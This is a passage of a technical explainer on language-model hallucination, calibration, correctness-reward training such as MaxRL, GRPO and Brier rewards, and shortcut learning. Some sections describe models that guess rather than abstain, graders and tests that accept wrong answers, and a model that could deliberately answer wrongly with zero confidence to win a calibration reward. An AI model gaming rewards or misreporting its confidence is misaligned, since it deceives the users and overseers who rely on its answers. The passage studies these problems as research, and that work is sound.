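Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_valid is its error rate on the test. V and E are the sets of valid and false statements, so |V|/|E| is small when false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the miscalibration defined earlier, where T is the set of statements above the threshold.

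The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So above the threshold, the model generates false statements at least twice as often as it misclassifies them in the test.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the model labels false. If the model is calibrated, the probability that it generates a statement from below the threshold differs from the source's by at most δ. Valid statements can make up only a small part of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

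The bound is easiest to see for a single birthday question that the source always answers with the date. The question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

| Model's answer | err_valid | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date, with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |
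| Always the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 1 |

A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors but is poorly calibrated, since that answer never appears in the source. Poor calibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors, though, because the model that always gives the same wrong date is also poorly calibrated.

### Facts that appear once

The bound is only useful if we know how well a model could do on the test. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and no other fact helps to predict it. Birthdays are a good example. If the training data contain N question-and-answer pairs, let sr be the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once, divided by N. Answers of "I don't know" don't count as answers here, so they lower this share. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

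$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter mainly because they help estimate how many facts are missing from it, using an estimator Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about one in five. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model gets nearly all of those questions wrong, though it may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once.

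The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 20 people appear once each and 80 people appear ten times each, the share is 20 out of 820 mentions, or 2.4%. The error rate likewise depends on how often questions about each person come up.

The guarantee is also weak unless the dataset is large. With a million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8%. With a hundred million examples, it is 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a fast algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than sr + 13/√N. For large datasets, the share of facts seen once is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can have.

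For country capitals, the share is almost zero because every capital appears many times. The bound therefore doesn't imply that models must make errors about capitals, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theory assumes that the training data have no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. A more serious limit is that few facts are completely arbitrary. A person's native language, for example, is partly predictable from their name and country, so a model can do better than chance on people who weren't in its training data.

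Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though publications tend to appear in many places online, so these errors need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database. The theorem also covers this case, because a model that can't represent the difference between valid and false statements will do badly on the test.

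"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a model that looks only at the last two words. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

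### Whether false statements are inevitable

*Calibrated language models must hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) presented an earlier version of the theory that left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. It concluded that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods once the unseen facts have enough probability, and that it states them at a rate roughly equal to that probability. *Innovation* (2026) separates these two conclusions, strengthens the first, and adds new lower bounds on the rate.

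Kalai and colleagues argue that this makes hallucination inevitable only for base models, not for language models in general. They give the example of a program with a database of questions and a calculator, which could answer the stored questions, do sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. They argue that further training should move a model away from this kind of calibration, and they blame hallucinations that persist after that training on tests graded by accuracy, which reward guessing.

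"Calibration" here refers to how often a model generates each text. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday has a large δ, but it could still give odds that reflect its uncertainty when asked how likely a particular date is.

Xu and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, they define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer, and prove that no language model can avoid it on every input. This conflicts less with the database example than it seems to, because their definition would presumably count even an honest "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a true answer exists, and most users would not.

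However, Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The database program is an extreme case, since it never hallucinates but can't write a letter or a story.

### Tests of the theory

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relation in controlled simulations. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero.

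They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was largest when many facts appeared only once. Hallucination thus responded to both of the main terms in the bound. The direction of the miscalibration at different levels of confidence mattered as well as its amount. This fits the proof, where miscalibration reduces errors only if the model generates low-probability statements less often than the source does.

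These results are good evidence for the theory in the setting it describes. But the dataset had only about 5,000 examples, and the experimenters controlled how often each fact appeared. Nobody can easily count how often every fact appears in trillions of tokens of web text.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors that missing facts could not explain. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the description was about. They also asked separate questions to check whether the model could supply the relevant fact about each scientist. The models could not search the web. These are the results for 2,925 descriptions:

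| Model | Setting | Error rate | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
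| DeepSeek V3.2 | reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |

In six of the eight settings, most errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. It got both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, the model made no errors in six of the eight settings. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the descriptions.

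Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to common associations in the training text. Special relativity appears so often with Einstein that a model may answer "Einstein" even when the question describes a physicist who did *not* formulate it. Everyday questions can produce the same kind of error. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

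Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest form of this explanation, that models just favour famous names. Hu and colleagues conclude that the associations must be more specific, such as between a person and a particular award, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

The study doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues. Their bound is a minimum and applies to calibrated models, and the models in the study had all had further training, so they may not have been calibrated. The test also counted "I don't know" as an error. But the study shows that the share of missing facts can be a poor guide to a model's total error rate.

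Common facts can also keep a model from learning rare ones during pretraining. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus where "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand.

An ideal learner would not make this mistake, because the text is perfectly predictable from the brand. Liu and colleagues understate the pressure to learn the rare fact, because they write the objective as a weighted sum of probabilities, without the logarithm. Under log loss, ignoring the brand adds about 6.9 nats of loss on every sentence about Brand B. But averaged over all sentences, it adds only about 0.008 nats, so a network with limited capacity could well fail to correct the mistake.

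Results on PopQA, a set of factual questions with many obscure subjects, suggest that language models often give a wrong answer even when the right one is among their most probable candidates. The base version of Qwen3-8B answered 16% of the questions correctly, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 37%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 24% and 49%. Further training on facts with log loss raised Qwen's accuracy to 39%. Adding a second loss, which lowers the probability of the model's most likely wrong answers, raised it to 49%.

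### Falsehoods in the training text

Real training text also contains errors, and log loss trains a model to reproduce them as often as they occur. If 30% of the pages that discuss cracking your knuckles say that it causes arthritis, an ideal model will make this false claim 30% of the time when it writes such a page. Removing those pages would help, but it would not prevent false statements about a birthday that no page mentions.

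In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. GPT-3, the best model they tested, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and people answered 94% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other tests. A model that imitates text more closely will also repeat the misconceptions in that text.

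TruthfulQA is not a fair test of calibration, because its questions were chosen from those that people often get wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exclude it from their theory, which applies only when the questions resemble the training text.

Later models improved on TruthfulQA mainly through training after pretraining. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kalai and colleagues also report that training after pretraining reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The TruthfulQA questions have been public since 2021, so a recent model's high score may partly reflect memorised answers.

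## Training on correctness after pretraining

Log loss rewards a base model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is correct, so developers train the model further. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, they often use reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 if it does not. Nearly all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning use this kind of reward, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

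### Sampling and checking

Suppose a model answers a question by writing out some working and then a result. Let m(z) be the probability that it writes the attempt z, and let r(z) be the reward for that attempt. The probability that a sampled attempt is right, called the pass rate, is p = Σ m(z) r(z), where the sum covers every possible attempt. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p \;=\; \sum_z r(z)\,\nabla m(z) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim m}\big[\, r(z)\, \nabla \ln m(z) \,\big]$$

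The sum runs over too many possible attempts to compute directly, but a program can estimate the average on the right by sampling some attempts and checking each one. It then moves the parameters in the direction that makes the accepted attempts more probable. The formula doesn't use the derivative of r, so the checker can be any program, such as one that compares two numbers or runs software tests.

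The pass rate averaged over questions is the expected accuracy that İrsoy trained classifiers to maximize, so it changes smoothly with the model's parameters even though each reward is 0 or 1.

The reward applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces every token in an accepted attempt equally. A lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound proof.

The checking rule stays fixed during training, but the examples change with the model, because the model writes them. The model therefore practises on its own text, which it never does under teacher forcing. But it can only learn from successes it already has some chance of producing. If its pass rate on a question is 1%, then 16 attempts include at least one success only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

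### Correctness reward as the first term of log loss

A question with a checker also has a log loss, −ln p, where p is the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this loss with the correctness reward by expanding the logarithm as a series:

$$\ln p \;=\; -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. One minus this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Taking the gradient of each term gives

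$$\nabla \ln p \;=\; \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 \;+\; \dots$$

The correctness reward trains on pass@1, so it keeps only the first term. This leaves out more of log loss's gradient on harder questions. Relative to ∇p, the terms have sizes 1, 1 − p, (1 − p)² and so on, which add up to 1/p, the factor by which log loss's gradient is larger than expected accuracy's. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01, so the correctness reward supplies half of log loss's gradient when p = 0.5 and a hundredth of it when p = 0.01.

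If a model could learn to answer every question correctly, both objectives would lead to the same result. They differ when training has to favour some questions over others. Suppose one update would raise the pass rate on a hard question from 0.01 to 0.11, and another would raise it on an easy question from 0.80 to 0.90. Both updates add 0.10 to expected accuracy, but the first lowers the log loss by 2.40 nats and the second by only 0.12.

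On a single question, neither objective favours variety among correct solutions. The pass rate is the total probability of all correct solutions, so a model that always writes the same correct proof scores as well as one that alternates among five.

### Dividing by successes

The exact gradient of ln p would need infinitely many terms, but a method called MaxRL gives the first N of them with a small change to the usual procedure. As before, the program samples N attempts and adds up ∇ ln m(z) over the successes. It then divides the sum by the number of successes, K, instead of by N.

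To see why this works, consider the average of ∇ ln m(z) over successful attempts only. Its expected value is ∇p divided by p, which is ∇ ln p. The program gets such an average whenever it has at least one success, which happens with probability pass@N, and otherwise it makes no update. The expected update is therefore pass@N × ∇p / p, and the weight on ∇p is

$$w(p) \;=\; \frac{1 - (1-p)^N}{p}$$

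In MaxRL, the weight is 1 with one attempt per question, as for the ordinary correctness reward, and approaches 1/p as the number of attempts grows, as for log loss. More attempts normally only make the gradient estimate less noisy, but in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to log loss.

The main method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares with MaxRL is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the attempts at a question from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. This gives it a different weight again:

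| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, 128 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸)/p | 72.4 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Log loss | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives hard questions extra weight, though less than log loss does, and it gives very easy questions just as much.

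In practice MaxRL also subtracts the average reward, which reduces noise, and then divides by that average. If one attempt in ten is right, the average is 0.1, so the right attempt gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO divides by 0.3 instead, which gives weights of 3 and about −0.33. The change takes one line of code. (With the subtraction, N attempts match the first N − 1 terms of the series instead of N.)

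### Experiments with MaxRL

The first experiment used image classification, where log loss can be computed exactly. The researchers trained a network on ImageNet by having it guess a category and rewarding it when the guess was right. With a thousand categories, an untrained network is right about once in a thousand guesses. Training with the ordinary correctness reward made no meaningful progress even with many guesses per image, just as training on expected accuracy stalled on CIFAR-100. With enough guesses, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary training on log loss.

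The second experiment trained a network with 3 million parameters to solve mazes of 17 by 17 squares, using a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than the unscaled correctness reward with 128. It also needed only 16 attempts to beat GRPO with 128.

The third experiment trained a language model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a small fixed dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. The unscaled reward and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving when training ended after 50.

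Finally, the researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, making 16 attempts at each. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL had similar or better pass@1 than GRPO. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to have the same chance of finding a right answer. This reduction depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the right answer from the samples. Software tests or a proof checker may come close, but a person asking a factual question usually has no such checker.

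These results favour MaxRL in every setting tried, but the models were small by current standards. The method is also limited to rewards of 0 or 1.

### Diversity at high k

Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@k. Suppose the first always solves half the questions and never solves the others, while the second solves every question half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first still solves 50% of the questions and the second solves 99.9%.

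There is good evidence that training on correctness can push a model towards the first pattern. In the GSM8K experiment, pass@k fell sharply during training under both the unscaled reward and GRPO. The Qwen3 models trained with GRPO also lost pass@k at large k, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* cites two earlier studies with similar findings (Yue et al., 2025; Wu et al., 2026). GRPO and the unscaled reward drove the pass rates on individual questions towards 0 or 1. In the maze experiment, pass@k under these two methods ended up almost equal to pass@1, so extra attempts hardly helped.

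But training on correctness does not always lower pass@k. MaxRL used the same checkers and 0-or-1 rewards as GRPO, and its pass@k on the Qwen3 models was higher than both the base model's and the GRPO version's in 7 of 8 comparisons. On GSM8K, its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the training. How training weights the questions therefore matters a great deal.

The researchers suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy questions contributes to the drop in pass@k. That weighting can't be the whole explanation, because pass@k on GSM8K also fell with the unscaled reward, which gives easy questions no extra weight. Repeated training on a small dataset may be another cause.

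Giving hard questions more weight isn't always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives with weight p^(−γ), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Setting γ = 0 gives the correctness reward, and γ = 1 gives log loss. At p = 0.01, the weight is 10 for γ = 0.5, 100 for γ = 1 and 1,000 for γ = 1.5. Large weights make training noisier because they multiply updates that rest on one or two lucky successes.

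Zheng also compares the objectives by how much one small step of fixed length improves a chosen metric. In a simplified model where questions don't interfere with each other, the best weight for a question is proportional to how much a small rise in p improves the metric. If the metric is pass@1, every question should get the same weight, so the plain correctness reward is best for the next step. This fits MaxRL's slow start on GSM8K. But the argument is theoretical and doesn't show which weights are best over thousands of steps.

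### Log loss read as a reward

*Diversity or Precision?* treats next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. Suppose the model gives the right token, the one in the text, a probability of p. It samples a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1/p if the token is right and 0 otherwise. It samples the right token with probability p, so the expected update is p × (1/p) × ∇ ln p = ∇ ln p, the same as under log loss. If p is 0.01, the model would sample the right token once in a hundred tries on average and get a reward of 100. Pretraining doesn't need to sample the right token, because the text supplies it.

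The researchers, most of them at Tencent, then changed the reward for the right token to

$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0 this is ordinary log loss. A negative β raises the reward, mostly for tokens that are already fairly probable. At p = 0.5, the reward is 2.28 with β = −0.25, 2 with β = 0 and 1.63 with β = 0.5, while at p = 0.01 all three are close to 100. A negative β hardly changes the ideal probabilities. In the tea example, β = −0.25 moves them from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. In real networks, though, a negative β clearly lowered the entropy of the predictions, while perplexity ended up about the same.

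The researchers pretrained three models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, trained them on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning content, and then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics. They wanted to know whether a base model with more varied predictions would explore better, and found that one with less varied predictions did. On the two smaller models, the version pretrained with β = −0.25 did better than the version with β = 0.5 on average accuracy, majority voting over 128 answers, and pass@64. The β = 0.5 models quickly lost entropy once reinforcement learning began, and their answers became much shorter.

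Another setting kept the usual reward for the right token but gave −0.1 to any token outside the model's 100 most probable. It also did well, and beat ordinary log loss by a clear margin on the 10-billion-parameter model.

The gains appeared mainly in larger models and later stages. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the average score over 19 benchmarks after pretraining hardly differed between β = −0.25 (31.4), ordinary log loss (31.6) and β = 0.5 (31.1).

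This result is compatible with the concern about lost diversity because entropy per token and pass@k measure different things. Entropy can be high because a model spreads probability over several good solutions, or because it gives small amounts of probability to unsuitable tokens, which lowers both pass@1 and pass@k. Training that lowers entropy can reduce the probability of unsuitable tokens while preserving the different solutions. The base models with lower entropy had higher pass@k on mathematics and code.

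### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

A checker that accepts only right answers gives a reward of 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 on average. Training on a correctness reward thus pushes a model away from "I don't know" on every question where it ever guesses right.

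Tests graded by accuracy have the same effect less directly, because developers use the scores to choose among versions of a model. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under the grading instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

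The traditional remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L, which is above 0 exactly when c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3, which is also the value in the later *Nature* paper. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.

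Giving credit for "I don't know" works equally well. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" scores t, then answering is again worthwhile only when c > t. Some school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers and told students so in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models with an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is large.

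### The SimpleQA experiment

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues tests this idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
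| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When told in the question that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini also guessed and became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower because it left more questions unanswered rather than because it had less knowledge.

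The main experiment tried a simple way of reducing false answers on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it gave none. These are the results without a stated scoring rule, with the wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
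|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method cut wrong answers by between a third and about two thirds but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised the score of all four models at every penalty tried, including zero. At zero, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of giving none. The gain there is less impressive because the model no longer lost accuracy by not answering.

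At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty for errors. Stating the penalty is therefore not enough by itself to produce good judgement about when to answer. The experiment also changed only the prompts and trained no models, so it shows which methods would score well on such a test, but not what a model would learn from such a reward. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

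### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues put the incentive into training instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the correctness reward, and the second is a Brier score for the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

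One might worry that a model could earn more by choosing answers that are easy to be honest about, such as obviously wrong ones. A short calculation shows that it can't. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

$$p - \big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\big] \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

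Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. If a model has probability p of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward would be p minus the entropy of a binary outcome with probability p. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. A model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight would lower this threshold but never to zero, because near p = 0 the entropy rises more steeply than any multiple of p. Damani and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule works here if it is bounded, as the Brier score is.

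They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that many questions couldn't be answered with certainty. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets. Calibration error here is the ECE of the confidence that the model states in words:

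| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On both sets of questions, the model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error close to its error rate, as it would if it claimed to be certain of every answer. Its stated confidence was therefore useless. The base model's stated confidence was also poor. This is consistent with the finding that base models are often well calibrated, because that finding concerned the probabilities of their answers, not what they write about their own confidence.

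In a second run on mathematics problems, adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% with correctness alone.

The longer reasoning about uncertainty explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

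An alternative is to keep the correctness reward unchanged and train a second network to predict which answers are right. This worked nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but less well on the other datasets, with an error of 0.24. It also requires running two large models.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers. The reward also doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know", because guessing a random birthday with an honest confidence of 1/365 still has an expected reward slightly above 0. But the guess now comes with a low stated confidence, so a user or program can discard answers below whatever threshold suits the purpose.

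### When the checker is wrong

So far we have assumed that the checker makes no mistakes. If it does make them, the formula for the gradient stays the same, but p becomes the probability that the checker accepts an attempt rather than the probability that the attempt is right.

Benchmarks often use language models as graders, because the same answer can take many forms, such as 1.5 and 3/2. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders make errors even in mathematics and sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard question is right 20% of the time, while the grader accepts a long, confident, wrong answer 30% of the time. Training on the grader's scores then raises the probability of the wrong answer.

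Software tests can have the same flaw. The benchmark SWE-bench accepts a change to a program if it passes a set of tests, so a change that works only in the tested cases counts as a full success.

Wrongly accepted answers have more effect on methods that give more weight to rare successes. If a question is beyond the model's ability, any accepted attempt is probably a checker's mistake. When the checker accepts one attempt out of 16, the ordinary correctness reward divides that attempt's contribution to the update by 16, the total number of attempts, while MaxRL divides it by 1, the number accepted.

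A reward can also fail with a perfect checker if its formula leaves out something people care about. Some earlier methods rewarded only the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that a capable model could get a perfect score under such a reward by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence.

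## What a loss leaves undetermined about the learned system

A loss scores only a model's outputs on its training examples. If two models give the same outputs on all of those examples, they have the same loss, whatever they output for other inputs. Training on more data constrains the outputs for more inputs, but not for all of them. Log loss is strictly proper, so with unlimited data its minimum fixes the probabilities for every input that the source produces. The minimum doesn't determine what the model outputs for inputs that the source never produces, or how the network computes its outputs.

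### Cows on grass

Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network could tell them apart by the animal's shape or by the colour of the ground. Both rules label every training photograph correctly, so neither accuracy nor log loss can distinguish between them. A test set from the same source can't either, because its cows also stand on grass. The rules disagree only on a photograph such as one of a cow on a beach.

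*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls the grass rule a shortcut, a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. Real networks have made this mistake with cows, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

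If the data contain a few exceptions, a model can lower its log loss by learning shape. Suppose half the photographs show cows, and 1% of those cows stand on sand. The best model that looks only at the ground is then right 99.5% of the time and has an average log loss of 0.028 nats. A model that recognises shapes could bring the loss to zero. The ideal learner would therefore use shape, but learning it lowers a real network's loss by only 0.028 nats, and the network could get the same reduction on the training set by memorising the few exceptions.

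Geirhos and colleagues add that log loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. When the grass rule already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the loss's gradient with respect to that label's logit is only −0.01, so training on the photograph does very little to make the network learn about shape as well.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the categories, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. A convolutional network would have had trouble learning this shortcut, because its design makes location hard to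 use. Both networks can train on the same loss, so this difference in what they learn comes from their architecture.

### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks with the same design, data and loss often take different shortcuts. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This differs from cases where the wrong rule is the most accurate one on that data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, the most accurate model has to use the ink, and every well-trained network will have the same fault.

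To test for underspecification, they trained 50 copies of an image network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single pretrained version. They then tested all of them on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

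| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones.

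The seed explains only a small part of the failure, though. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while the copies typically differed from each other by two or three.

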